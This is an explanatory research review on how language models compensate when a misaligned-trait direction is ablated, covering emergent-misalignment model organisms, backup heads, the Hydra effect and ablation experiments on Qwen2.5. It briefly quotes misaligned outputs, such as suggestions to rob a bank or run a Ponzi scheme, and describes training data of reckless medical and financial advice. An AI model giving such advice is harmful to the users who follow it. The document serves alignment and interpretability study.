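# Self-repair after ablating a misaligned-trait direction in a language model

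## What the ablation test claims and how compensation can mislead it

In an ablation test, a researcher removes part of a neural network's internal activity and checks how this affects its behaviour. Safety researchers use the test on a language model with a bad disposition, such as a tendency to recommend crimes or dangerous medical choices. They find a direction in the model's activations that seems to carry the disposition, delete it while the model runs, and check whether the bad answers stop.

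After an ablation, later layers of the model can change their output in a way that offsets the deletion. Interpretability researchers call this self-repair, or compensation. Because of it, a trait can survive even if the ablation targeted the right direction. Most evidence for compensation comes from ablating single components on tasks where the outcome is one next word, so applying it to a trait that runs through whole answers is an extrapolation.

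### The residual stream

Current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps, at each token position, a vector of thousands of numbers that passes up through the layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues called this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). The residual stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers so far have added, and it does no processing of its own.

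Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention heads read the stream at one token position and write to the stream at another, so they move information along the text. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) works on each position separately and transforms what it finds there. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the stream after layer ℓ as

h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), for k from 1 to ℓ,

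leaving out the normalisation that rescales the vector before each component reads it. After the last layer the model turns the stream into a score for every possible next token.

Whatever a component adds stays in the stream unless a later one removes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this by reading a signal and writing its negative. Every later component also reads the accumulated sum, so altering the stream at layer 20 changes the input to layer 21 and every layer above it. Those layers may then write something different, and compensation occurs when the difference offsets the alteration.

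### Emergent misalignment and its model organisms

To test whether a method can locate a bad trait, researchers need a model that they know has one. A model organism is a model deliberately trained to have such a trait.

Most model organisms in this literature show emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour that follows fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset) on narrow harmful data. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Most of the effect disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that, in their experiment, 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to 48 preregistered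 questions were misaligned.

Training a model on bad advice can make it broadly misaligned, just as training it on bad code can. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Training on each field produced broad misalignment. When a user asked the model trained on wrong car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

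Ablation studies mostly use smaller models with public weights, because the researcher has to edit activations directly. Turner and colleagues released three model organisms that recur throughout this work, trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes similar data, including confident advice to stop a prescribed medicine on one's own or to ignore a sport's documented safety practices. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) also has similar data, with answers that recommend putting an emergency fund into volatile assets or borrowing to speculate.

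These organisms behave well most of the time. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained their own versions from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and asked each one 168 questions outside its training topic. The medical organism gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the financial one 34.5% and the sports one 27.3%. Training on insecure code induces less misalignment in small models. In Nadaf's 14-billion-parameter fine-tunes, it produced only 1.8 to 5.2% misaligned answers, slightly fewer than the supposedly harmless educational version. Ablation has almost no misalignment to remove in an organism like that, so a null result provides very little information.

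### Computing a trait direction

The usual recipe is a difference of averages. Haseeb and Tahir took 50 prompts, each with one misaligned and one aligned answer, and ran both answers through the organism. At a given layer they averaged the residual stream over the tokens of each answer, subtracted the aligned average from the misaligned one, and averaged the 50 differences:

d = (1/N) Σ (h̄_misaligned − h̄_aligned), and v = d / |d|.

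Averaging within each answer first keeps long answers from counting more than short ones. Dividing d by its length gives a unit vector v, the trait direction for that layer. The trait signal of an activation h is v·h, its component along v.

A difference of averages picks up everything that differs between the two sets of answers. If the misaligned answers are also shorter or blunter, v will partly encode length or bluntness, and Haseeb and Tahir warn that their direction may encode content or style. To control for content, Nadaf had the model read the same response twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the same speaker as cautious. Since the response tokens were identical, the difference reflected how the speaker had been described. This gave a subspace of four directions for each topic instead of a single vector,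 and about 18% of the core shared across topics still overlapped with a comparable subspace for style.

### Removing the direction

Directional ablation subtracts the component along v and leaves the rest of the activation alone:

h′ = h − v(v·h).

As an example, in a stream with only two dimensions, the trait direction is v = (0.6, 0.8) and the activation is h = (4, 2). The trait signal is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4. Ablation subtracts 4v = (2.4, 3.2), leaving h′ = (1.6, −1.2), whose trait signal is 0.6 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 1.2 = 0. The activation's component along (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to v, is 2 both before and after the ablation.

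Ablation sets the trait signal to zero, which may not be its normal value. If well-behaved answers have an average signal of 1 along v, the ablation overshoots the normal level. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024), which applies the same formula to the direction behind a model's refusals, points out that the resulting activation is not guaranteed to be meaningful. In one recurrent language model, the ablation reduced the output to nonsense.

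The formula also acts only at the layers and token positions where the researcher applies it. Suppose the researcher in the example ablates at layer 20, and an MLP at layer 25 then adds (1.2, 1.6), which is two units of v. This brings the trait signal back up to 2. If the MLP adds the same two units in the intact model, it is writing along v independently of the ablation. If it adds them only after the ablation, it is compensating and has restored half of what the researcher removed. The stream after layer 25 is identical in both cases, so the researcher can tell them apart only by comparing with the intact run.

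### Scoring the behaviour

The organism answers open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second language model, the judge, rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. Nadaf follows Betley and colleagues in counting an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment and at least 50 on coherence. Haseeb and Tahir use the same alignment threshold but raise the coherence threshold to 70. Wang and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires malicious intent to harm or control people, or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. They do not count a wish for more power alone, and they resample incoherent answers. The question sets also differ, ranging from eight questions to well over a hundred. Percentages from different papers therefore cannot be compared directly, and an ablation's effect can be measured only by comparing the same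 organism with and without it, using the same questions and judge.

The coherence bar matters in ablation work because a model that produces gibberish gives no misaligned answers. Nadaf saw a version of this when adding the trait subspace to a healthy model. Beyond a certain strength, the measured rate of misalignment fell, even though 87% of the answers that were still coherent were misaligned. Anyone who claims that an ablation lowered the rate should also report how many answers stayed coherent.

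Judges are coarse as well. Nadaf's used only about ten distinct alignment scores, so a cut-off at 30 mostly counted how often the judge wrote one particular number. His main measure is instead a log-probability margin. For each question q the researcher fixes one misaligned answer a⁺ and one aligned answer a⁻ in advance, and computes

M = average of log p(a⁺ | q) − average of log p(a⁻ | q)

over all the questions. Haseeb and Tahir also divide each answer's log-probability by its number of tokens. To take invented figures, if an organism gives the misaligned answers −1.5 per token and the aligned ones −1.7, the margin is 0.2; if an ablation moves these to −1.8 and −1.6, the margin drops to −0.2.

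The margin picks up small shifts that a judge would miss, but it only compares the model's preference for two prepared texts. Haseeb and Tahir caution that it does not directly estimate how often the model would produce a misaligned answer on its own. Its two halves can also move separately, so it is safer to report both. In Nadaf's experiments, the aligned half rose under both harmful and harmless fine-tuning, for reasons he could not identify.

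### The inference and the two errors

If deleting the direction removes the behaviour, the behaviour depends on the direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* expresses this kind of dependence as a necessity score, which is one minus the ratio of the measurement after ablation to the measurement before it. If ablation reduces misaligned answers from 40% to 10%, the score is 0.75.

Even this positive inference needs controls, because removing anything from a network may disturb it. The survey recommends comparing the result with random ablations of matched size and checking behaviours that should not change. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) concludes that an ablation is not sufficient evidence by itself, because the researcher may have removed the wrong quantity, the score may already be at its floor, and an apparently specific effect may fail to replicate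 on held-out data. That paper concerns single attention heads, but all three problems apply to a trait direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a still weaker claim for the same projection formula, treating it as a test of whether a direction is relevant to refusal rather than as proof that the direction mediates refusal.

The reverse inference is much weaker, because a behaviour that depended on the direction can survive the ablation if the rest of the network compensates. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) write in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair can make an ablation understate a component's importance and can also mislead researchers about what the component did. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe the Hydra effect, in which a dormant backup becomes active when a component is lost, and note that standard scores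 then underrate both the component and its backup. For trait directions, this can lead to two mistakes.

A trait may be present at a layer even if ablating it there has little effect. Suppose ablating at layer 20 lowers the misaligned rate from 40% to 36%, while ablating at layer 30 lowers it to 8%. The model may already have been using the signal at layer 20, with the layers in between compensating for its loss. Ablation at layer 30 may have a larger effect only because few layers remain after it to compensate. The numbers would be the same if components between the two layers wrote the signal independently, or if the model assembled the trait only after layer 20. Haseeb and Tahir traced their direction at layer 23 because the organisms differed most consistently from the original model there, and they say explicitly that this does not show where the misalignment first arises.

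The other mistake is to conclude that the direction is wrong because some misalignment remains. When Nadaf projected his subspace out of a finished organism as it generated answers, 36.0% of the misalignment disappeared (95% interval 16.6 to 51.9%), while removing a random subspace of the same size changed almost nothing, so the subspace clearly matters. Nadaf says he cannot tell from his measurement whether the other two thirds remains because it is expressed through other routes or because the removal was too weak. Compensation could also explain it.

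It would be just as careless to blame compensation whenever an ablation has less effect than expected, because then no ablation result could show that a researcher was wrong about a direction. Compensation means that later components change what they write because of the ablation, and that change needs to be measured separately.

### Three ways for a trait to come back

Researchers say a trait "came back" after an ablation to describe quite different events. One is compensation, which happens within a single forward pass (one run of the network from its input to its scores for the next token). The ablation removes the trait signal at one layer, and later components restore some of it before the model outputs that token.

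A trait can also return through the generated text, because each token the model produces becomes part of the input for the next. If the weakened trait still produces an opening line that tells the user to stop taking a medicine, every later position can attend to that line, and a fluent continuation will tend to agree with it. This can happen without any component offsetting the ablation. The log-probability margin excludes this effect because it uses the same answer text with and without the ablation. If a trait stays weak on fixed text and reappears only in free generation, it has probably returned through the generated text.

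Finally, re-formation is the return of a trait through changes to the weights. Directional ablation changes activations during a run but leaves the weights as they were, so a developer who wants a lasting fix must edit the weights or train the model further. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) reports that misalignment re-emerged under extended training despite a penalty designed to block it, and Nadaf found the disposition still in place after three different weight edits. Compensation needs no training and is present on the first run after an ablation, so a trait that is absent at first and reappears hundreds of training steps later needs a different explanation.

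## How later layers offset an ablation

To tell whether later layers have offset an ablation, a researcher needs to know how far the model's output would have moved if those layers' own outputs had stayed the same. A component affects the next token directly, by adding a vector to the residual stream that carries through to the output, and indirectly, by changing the input of every later component that reads the stream. Research on self-repair starts by measuring these two effects separately.

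### Direct and total effects

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, took their definitions from causal inference. Let Y be the outcome, Z the component's output, z its normal value on a given prompt, and z′ the value the researcher substitutes. M stands for all the other activations and m for their normal values on that prompt. Then

total effect = Y(Z = z′) − Y(Z = z),

direct effect = Y(Z = z′, M = m) − Y(Z = z).

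The total effect of a substitution is the change in output when the network recomputes everything after it. The direct effect is the change in output when the researcher holds every other activation at its normal value, so the substitution can affect the output only through the residual stream.

The outcome is usually a logit, the score the model gives to one possible next token. Each token has an unembedding vector in the model's last matrix, and its logit is the dot product of that vector with the normalised residual stream, apart from a constant. Since the stream is a sum of component outputs, the logit is also a sum if the normalisation is held fixed. We can therefore calculate each component's term from an ordinary run, without ablating anything. Only components that write at the final token position have such a term, because anything written elsewhere must pass through an attention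 head before it can affect the logit.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call this term itself the head's direct effect, and they define

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5. Ablating it brings this to about zero, so ΔDE is −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, which means that something downstream made up 0.3 of the missing 0.5. If the logit had fallen by 0.7, the formula would give −0.2. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage, because later components worked worse without the head.

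The formula has a limitation that matters for traits. A component in an early layer may affect the output almost entirely through later components, and its direct effect is then too close to zero to serve as a useful baseline. McGrath and colleagues found this pattern in early layers, where ablations had large total effects and almost no direct effect. Ahmad and colleagues add that direct readouts become less reliable further from the output, which they say is why earlier studies found compensating components only in late layers. Compensation may well occur in the middle of the network too, but this method would tend to miss it.

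### Backup heads

The first known case of self-repair comes from GPT-2 Small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how the model completes a sentence that mentions Mary and John going to a store and then breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, and they measured the margin between the two names as the logit for Mary minus the logit for John. They traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads. Near the end of the circuit, three heads, which they called name movers, attend to Mary and copy the name to the output.

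Wang and colleagues then removed all three name movers at once. They used mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over a reference set, in this case sentences of the same form with three unrelated names. The margin fell by only 5%. When they searched again for heads with a direct effect, they found new ones and called the eight strongest "backup name movers". In the intact model, only four of these behaved much like name movers. Two others copied both names equally, and two mostly copied John, the wrong answer.

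Gong and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 on their own prompts. Removing the three name movers lowered the margin from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To check whether this rise had kept the margin up, they removed the name movers again while freezing the backups at their outputs in the intact model. The margin fell by a further 0.57, about half of what the backups had gained, presumably because other components reacted to the freezing. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

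In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation of why the backup heads become active. They multiplied the weight matrices of the name movers with those of later heads and found that a backup head attends less to a name once a name mover has copied it. If the name mover is ablated, the backup's attention returns to the name and the backup copies it instead.

McDougall and colleagues tested whether the copied name is the signal that suppresses the backup heads. They took the changes that ablating the name movers causes in the residual stream, removed the part along Mary's unembedding vector, and fed the rest to the backup heads. Most backup heads contributed about as much as they did with the full changes. The signal that controls them therefore lies mainly orthogonal to the direction that directly raises the answer's logit, though they did not identify it.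 Deleting the direction most closely tied to an output may thus leave the trigger for compensation in place.

### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues left open whether backups existed outside the special case they studied. McGrath and colleagues answered this a year later with a different task and a much larger model, a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla. They used 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a dataset of factual statements, such as one naming the sport Honus Wagner played.

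In "The Hydra Effect", McGrath et al. ablated one whole attention or MLP layer at a time. They used resample ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on another prompt. Since a single replacement is noisy, they took replacements from 15 other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the ablation did less damage than losing the layer's direct effect alone would have done. They had expected at least as much damage, because an ablation could also break later computation.

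In individual runs, ablating the attention layer at layer 18 made the one at layer 20 contribute much more to the answer than it did in the intact model, while the other attention layers hardly changed. This is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

The response was measured across the dataset by summing the changes in direct effect of every layer after the ablated one and comparing the sum with the direct effect the ablation had removed. At middle layers, where the response was strongest, the later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23, the response explained 92% of the variance in how the later layers' contributions changed. This figure measures how predictable the response was from prompt to prompt, not how much of the logit was restored. Almost all of the response at layer 23 came from MLPs rather than attention layers,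 through a different mechanism.

### Erasure and its release

In the intact Chinchilla model, some late MLP layers lowered the logit of the token the model favoured, an effect McGrath and colleagues call erasure. When they ablated an attention layer that promoted the token, these MLPs lowered its logit less.

In a simple example from Rushing and Nanda, component P adds x to a logit and a later component N responds by adding −0.7x, so together they contribute 0.3x. Because N responds to P, ablating P also removes the −0.7x. The logit falls by only 0.3x although P's direct effect was x, and the formula gives a self-repair of 0.7x. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. N was already cancelling most of P's output before the ablation, and it stops doing so afterwards rather than taking over P's function.

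A toy model from McGrath and colleagues shows how an eraser differs from a true backup. Let the output be y = x + f, where x normally equals some input u and f is the later component's contribution. An eraser computes f = −x, so y is always zero. A backup computes f = 0 while x is intact and f = u when x is missing, so y is always u. Ablating x leaves y unchanged in both cases, although the signal reaches the output only in the backup case.

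Attention heads can erase too. McDougall and colleagues studied an unusually clear example, head L10H7 in GPT-2 Small. Given the words "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict a repeat of "love". The head detects that prediction, attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers the model's prediction of it, which makes "war" more likely. The researchers call this copy suppression and found that it explains 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary text.

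In the name task, L10H7 and a similar head in the next layer suppress the correct name because the name movers are predicting a word that has already appeared. Once a researcher ablates the name movers, these two heads have less to suppress. They accounted for 39% of the self-repair that McDougall and colleagues measured among later heads. After the ablation, the backup heads attend more to Mary and copy the name, while the suppressors attend less to Mary and stop suppressing it.

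Rushing and Nanda traced erasure to single neurons by ablating heads just before the final MLP layer. In over 40% of the cases they examined in Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 compensated for at least a tenth of the lost direct effect. The neuron that contributed most to the repair was usually an eraser, with a negative effect in the intact run and a less negative one after the ablation.

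The neurons that contributed most to the repair also changed with the prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of tokens. Rushing and Nanda also suspect that about 40% of the neurons in the layer make small changes that largely cancel out. Removing a fixed list of eraser neurons would therefore not reliably stop the repair.

### Normalisation

The model can also offset an ablation without any head or neuron changing its output. Before multiplying the residual stream by the unembedding matrix, the model divides it by a scale proportional to its norm. If an ablation reduces the norm, the model divides by a smaller number, so everything left in the stream has a larger effect on the logits.

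Rushing and Nanda derived the size of this effect for a head in the last layer, with no attention head or MLP after it to react. Let r be the final stream, L the token's unembedding vector and ΔH the change in the head's output, and let S and S′ be the scales before and after the ablation. The logits before and after are

logit = (r·L)/S and logit′ = (r·L + ΔH·L)/S′.

Measured at the original scale, ΔDE = (ΔH·L)/S. Substituting this and subtracting the first logit from the second gives

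Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE.

For example, if the logit is 10, the ablated head's direct effect is 0.5, and the residual stream shrinks enough to make S/S′ equal to 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. The self-repair formula then gives 0.19, although every other component did what it did before.

The repair depends on S being larger than S′, which is likely when the head's output points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream. Rushing and Nanda checked this for a head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest. S exceeded S′ on 90.66% of these tokens with resample ablation, on 98.75% with mean ablation, and on all of them with zero ablation, which replaces the head's output with zeros. For another head in that model, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit.

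*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* estimates that normalisation restores around 30% of an ablated head's direct effect, averaged over many layers and models, but warns against treating this figure as precise. The raw percentages were too extreme to interpret, so the average covers only the top 2% of tokens, with each token's percentage capped between 0 and 100. Because of the cap, the paper says, the result could almost be read as normalisation outweighing the head's direct effect in 30% of cases. Elsewhere, it gives 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.

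Normalisation had a smaller role in later measurements. In the true/false task Ahmad and colleagues used, it explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked. Gong and colleagues reran their ablations with the normalisation scales fixed at their values from the intact model, and the backup heads still gained about 80% as much importance as they had without this change.

Ahmad and colleagues' figure may be so low partly because they measured a margin between the logits of right and wrong answers, whereas Rushing and Nanda measured one token's logit. For a margin, the first term of the formula becomes (S/S′ − 1) times the margin. With the same ratio of 1.02 and Gong and colleagues' margin of 2.57, that term is only about 0.05. A researcher who scores an ablation by a margin should therefore expect less repair from normalisation than the 30% figure, and can test for that repair by fixing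 the scales.

### How much of the loss comes back

Self-repair is usually partial. When McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers on factual prompts, later layers did not fully make up for the loss of any layer past layer 13. Rushing and Nanda also found incomplete repair in several model families when they ablated single attention heads on ordinary text.

Averages hide how erratically self-repair varies between tokens. Rushing and Nanda plotted results for 5,000 individual tokens in Pythia-410M and found that the same head could have almost no repair on one token and more than complete repair on another, meaning that the model predicted the correct token more strongly without the head than with it. Some heads had sizeable direct effects that bore no clear relation to what happened when they were ablated. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.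 Ahmad and colleagues dispute this and describe compensation as a fixed counterweight.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) give the clearest breakdown of the repair in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*. They ablated the heads that retrieve the correct name and split the repair exactly into three parts: weaker copy suppression, the net response of all other heads and MLPs, and normalisation. When they ablated ten heads in GPT-2 XL, the repair was 0.97 logits. Weaker copy suppression contributed 0.32 and the other heads and MLPs 0.51, leaving about 0.14 for normalisation.

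This part of the repair can restore no more than the suppressing heads took off the margin in the intact model. In GPT-2 XL that was 0.41 logits, and the ablation had already removed most of that suppression. As Gupta and colleagues ablated more heads, the other components accounted for a growing share of the repair.

They then compared six sizes of Pythia, a family of models trained on the same data in the same order. They adjusted the ablation in each model to remove a similar direct contribution. They measured the damage both with and without freezing selected backup heads and the suppressing heads at their outputs from the intact model. In the table, a negative loss means the margin rose, and the share offset is calculated from the two columns before it.

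| Model size | Contribution removed (logits) | Loss of margin | Share offset | Loss with responding heads frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | −0.067 | 108% | 0.728 |
| 1B | 0.795 | −0.226 | 128% | 0.815 |
| 1.4B | 0.756 | −0.027 | 104% | 0.464 |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.476 | 46% | 1.770 |
| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.561 | 32% | 0.905 |
| 12B | 0.851 | 0.581 | 32% | 1.018 |

Later layers more than offset the loss in the three smaller models but offset only about a third of it in the two largest, partly because small models suppress more. Suppression took off about 25% of the intact margin at 410M and about 5% at 12B, so the 12B model had much less suppression to release. The net response of the other attention heads was also smaller in the larger models.

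Backups can be important even when the net response is small, so adding up direct effects can understate the compensation. In the three largest models, freezing the responding heads produced a loss greater than the contribution removed, because those heads had been preventing further damage downstream. At 12B, freezing the backups alone increased the loss by about 0.30 logits, although the attention heads' net response was only 0.07.

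Gupta and colleagues saw the decline with size in a second model family, OPT, but only on the name task. Most of the misaligned models in the ablation studies have 3 to 14 billion parameters, which overlaps with this range. The table is still not a safe basis for predicting how much of a trait will come back, because the trait is a different behaviour and the models were trained differently.

### Why models repair themselves

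Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout was responsible for self-repair. Dropout switches off random parts of the network at each training step, which favors networks that spread a task over several components. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it, though it could still add to the effect. McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression in Pythia models trained without dropout, but it was weaker than in GPT-2. Those models also differ from GPT-2 in using separate matrices for input and output tokens, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of dropout.

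McGrath and colleagues suggested that even without dropout, training might sometimes break a component by accident, which would make the network more robust in the same way. They call this natural dropout. It would explain why a model can compensate for a kind of damage that never occurs in use, but they present it as conjecture and do not test it.

Rushing and Nanda favour another explanation, iterative inference. On this view, each layer updates the residual stream to reduce the remaining error in the model's answer. Several heads in different layers can make the same correction, and the earliest one to make it also removes the signal that the correction is still needed. If a researcher ablates that head, the signal remains and a later head makes the correction, without any component having to detect the ablation.

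Some of the evidence fits this idea well. The backup name movers also move names on ordinary text, so they don't act only as backups. When Rushing and Nanda gave them the stream that the name movers normally read, they began to move names in that task too. Rushing and Nanda also found heads that reduce their own effect: the more of a head's output they added to its input, the further its direct effect fell. Other evidence goes against the idea. The heads that attend to the previous token, and those that continue a repeated sequence, do not seem to be repaired. The name-completion circuit also contains steps that depend on earlier steps in a fixed order, which later layers could not easily repeat.

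Gupta and colleagues propose a related explanation for suppression. In the four smaller Pythia models, the preference for the right name rises above its final value in the middle layers and then falls back, and they suggest that the suppressing heads exist to correct this excess. If so, ablating the retrieval heads removes both the excess and the need to correct it. Gupta and colleagues observed that the excess and the suppression broadly developed together during training, but they did not manipulate either one.

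Some self-repair could also be a side effect of ablation itself. An ablation can put the network into a state that no input would produce, and Rushing and Nanda point to normalisation as a source of repair that is arithmetic, not learned. They recommend avoiding zero ablation where possible, or holding the normalisation fixed. This cannot be the whole explanation, because compensation also follows milder damage. Gupta and colleagues coarsely rounded the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M, which left the heads running. Their direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the margin fell by only 0.54.

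### Deleting a direction instead of a component

All these experiments damaged components, which is different from deleting a trait direction. After Wang and colleagues removed the name movers, later heads could still use anything other heads had written about the answer to the residual stream. Directional ablation at layer 20 removes the whole trait signal at that point, whichever earlier components wrote it, including anything a backup in layer 15 had written along the direction.

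Later components can rebuild the trait signal only from what the ablation left behind, such as information in other directions. For example, the residual stream may still represent that the user asked about a medicine and that the answer so far is reckless, and an MLP at layer 25 could use this to write a new component along v. This is possible in principle, since the control signal for the backup name movers lies mostly outside the answer's own direction.

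Later layers can also recover the trait signal from token positions that the researcher did not ablate. If the ablation covers only the answer tokens, the prompt tokens keep their trait signal, and an attention head in a later layer can copy it to the answer tokens. Ablating every position at layer 20 prevents this, because all the heads above that layer then read from a residual stream that no longer contains the signal.

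Anti-erasure can make an ablation look weak even though none of the trait signal returns. Suppose the trait signal is 4 at layer 20 and a later component cancels 70% of it, leaving 1.2 at the end. If a researcher deletes the signal at layer 20, the later component has nothing to cancel and the final signal is 0. The final signal has fallen by only 1.2, although the ablation removed 4. Anti-erasure could help the behaviour survive only indirectly, if the cancelling component also held back misaligned answers that arise through other directions and stopped doing so after the ablation.

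Normalisation cannot restore the deleted signal either, since scaling zero still gives zero, but it can strengthen whatever remains. Directional ablation shortens the stream whenever there is a trait signal to remove, because it reduces the squared length by exactly (v·h)². If the trait signal is 30% as long as the stream, the remaining length is √(1 − 0.09), or about 95% of the original. Dividing by this smaller length makes everything else about 5% larger, including any remaining preference for misaligned or aligned answers.

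Backup components and the Hydra effect are therefore the mechanisms most able to restore a trait signal, but nobody in this line of work had tested either on a trait signal. McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers and did not examine directions. They listed as an open question whether the Hydra effect occurs for features (properties the model represents internally) as well as for direct effects on logits. Rushing and Nanda measured only the repair of direct effects, which they call a strong limitation, and say it is unclear how far their mechanisms apply to other kinds of repair.

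## What happens when misaligned-trait directions are ablated

In two experiments on misaligned Qwen2.5 models, deleting a trait direction while the models answered questions eliminated between a third and a half of their misaligned answers. Compensation is one of several possible explanations for the misaligned answers that remained.

### Removing a persona subspace from a finished organism

Nadaf ran the more detailed of the two experiments on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model with 48 layers and a residual stream of 5,120 numbers. He extracted the directions from the original model, which had no misalignment training.

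He took each difference between two readings of the same answer, one with the writer described as reckless and one with the writer described as careful. He did this at each layer for 12 questions in each of four topics (medicine, finance, sports and code), and varied the wording of the description between questions.

To combine the differences, he stacked them into a matrix and took its leading singular vectors, which are the directions that account for most of the differences' combined squared length. For the ablation, he kept a separate set of up to four directions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30. If these directions are the columns of a matrix Q, each of unit length and at right angles to the others, the ablation replaces an activation h with

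h′ = h − QQᵀh.

This is the single-direction formula applied to up to four directions at once.

Nadaf used a published model organism that gave misaligned answers 27.9% of the time. The rate fell to 17.7% when he removed the subspace at all three layers during generation, and was 28.2% when he removed a random subspace instead. Each figure comes from 700 answers across 83 prompt clusters. He treats the cluster as the unit of analysis because answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other.

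Between about half and five sixths of the misalignment remained, given the wide interval around this reduction. Little of what remained can come from the original model, which gave no misaligned answers in 400 attempts at the eight standard questions.

Removing four random directions does not have this effect. The random subspace matched the persona subspace in its number of directions and its layers, but not in how heavily the model uses those directions. On average, four random directions account for 4/5,120, or about 0.08%, of the residual stream's squared length, and the persona subspace accounts for a much larger share. Nadaf did not run a control that removed an equally large share, so some of the reduction could come from deleting four heavily used directions, whatever they represent.

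Adding these directions gives better evidence that they carry misalignment. When Nadaf added the leading direction at each layer to the original model's activations, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned, a higher rate than the model organism's. A random vector of the same length produced no misaligned answers at that strength.

Nadaf also removed the subspace from a simpler organism, whose misalignment came from one steering direction (a vector added to the residual stream to change behaviour). After the ablation, the organism gave no misaligned answers in 2,800 attempts. This suggests that the ablation can remove misalignment completely when all of it comes from one direction. But Nadaf's table of experiments has no rate of misaligned answers for this organism without the ablation, so the size of the effect is unknown.

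He also found that applying the same projection throughout fine-tuning prevented misalignment from forming. The subspace therefore seems necessary for learning the trait, but seems to carry only part of it after training.

### Using the organism's own direction

Nadaf's subspace came from an aligned model, so it may miss some of what fine-tuning added. *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) uses a direction based on the difference between average activations on misaligned and aligned answers. In a Qwen2.5 model trained on openly harmful advice, removing the model's own direction lowered the misaligned rate from 21% to 10%.

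This is a larger proportional drop than Nadaf's, but it does not show that the organism's own direction works better than his subspace. The two experiments used different questions, model sizes and fine-tuning methods, and Drake and Eberstadt count misaligned answers as a share of all answers, including incoherent ones.

A direction taken from one organism may not work in another. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that the misaligned persona is only partly shared between models rather than being one universal axis. Nadaf found much closer agreement among his three organisms, whose activation shifts scored 0.90 on a similarity measure, compared with 0.11 for matched random adapters. All three had learned from bad advice, which may explain the agreement. A researcher who borrows a direction from another organism should first check that it works in the model under test, because it could fail even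 if the model's own direction would have worked.

### Deleting a direction and restoring attention heads

A third experiment, exploratory and run with a single random seed, compared removing a direction with another kind of repair. The misaligned model was a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained to give bad medical advice. The researcher ran it and the original model on the same prompts and copied the outputs of 17 attention heads, in layers 12 to 19, from the original into the misaligned model.

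The direction was the difference between the two models' average activations on medical prompts. Removing it raised the number of safe answers from 1 to 6 out of 15, while copying the 17 heads gave 27 safe answers out of 36. These figures come from different question sets and should not be set side by side. On the set of 36, the results were:

| Condition | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
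| Original model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Misaligned model | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Misaligned model, direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Misaligned model, 17 heads copied | 27 | 8 | 1 |

Copying the heads still did much better than ablation on the same questions. But ablation only deletes one component of the activation, while copying supplies the outputs a healthy model computed for the same question, which may include a good deal of correct medical content. The researcher had also chosen the 17 heads because copying them improved the model's choices on multiple-choice medical questions, and copying them shifted scores on unrelated science questions too.

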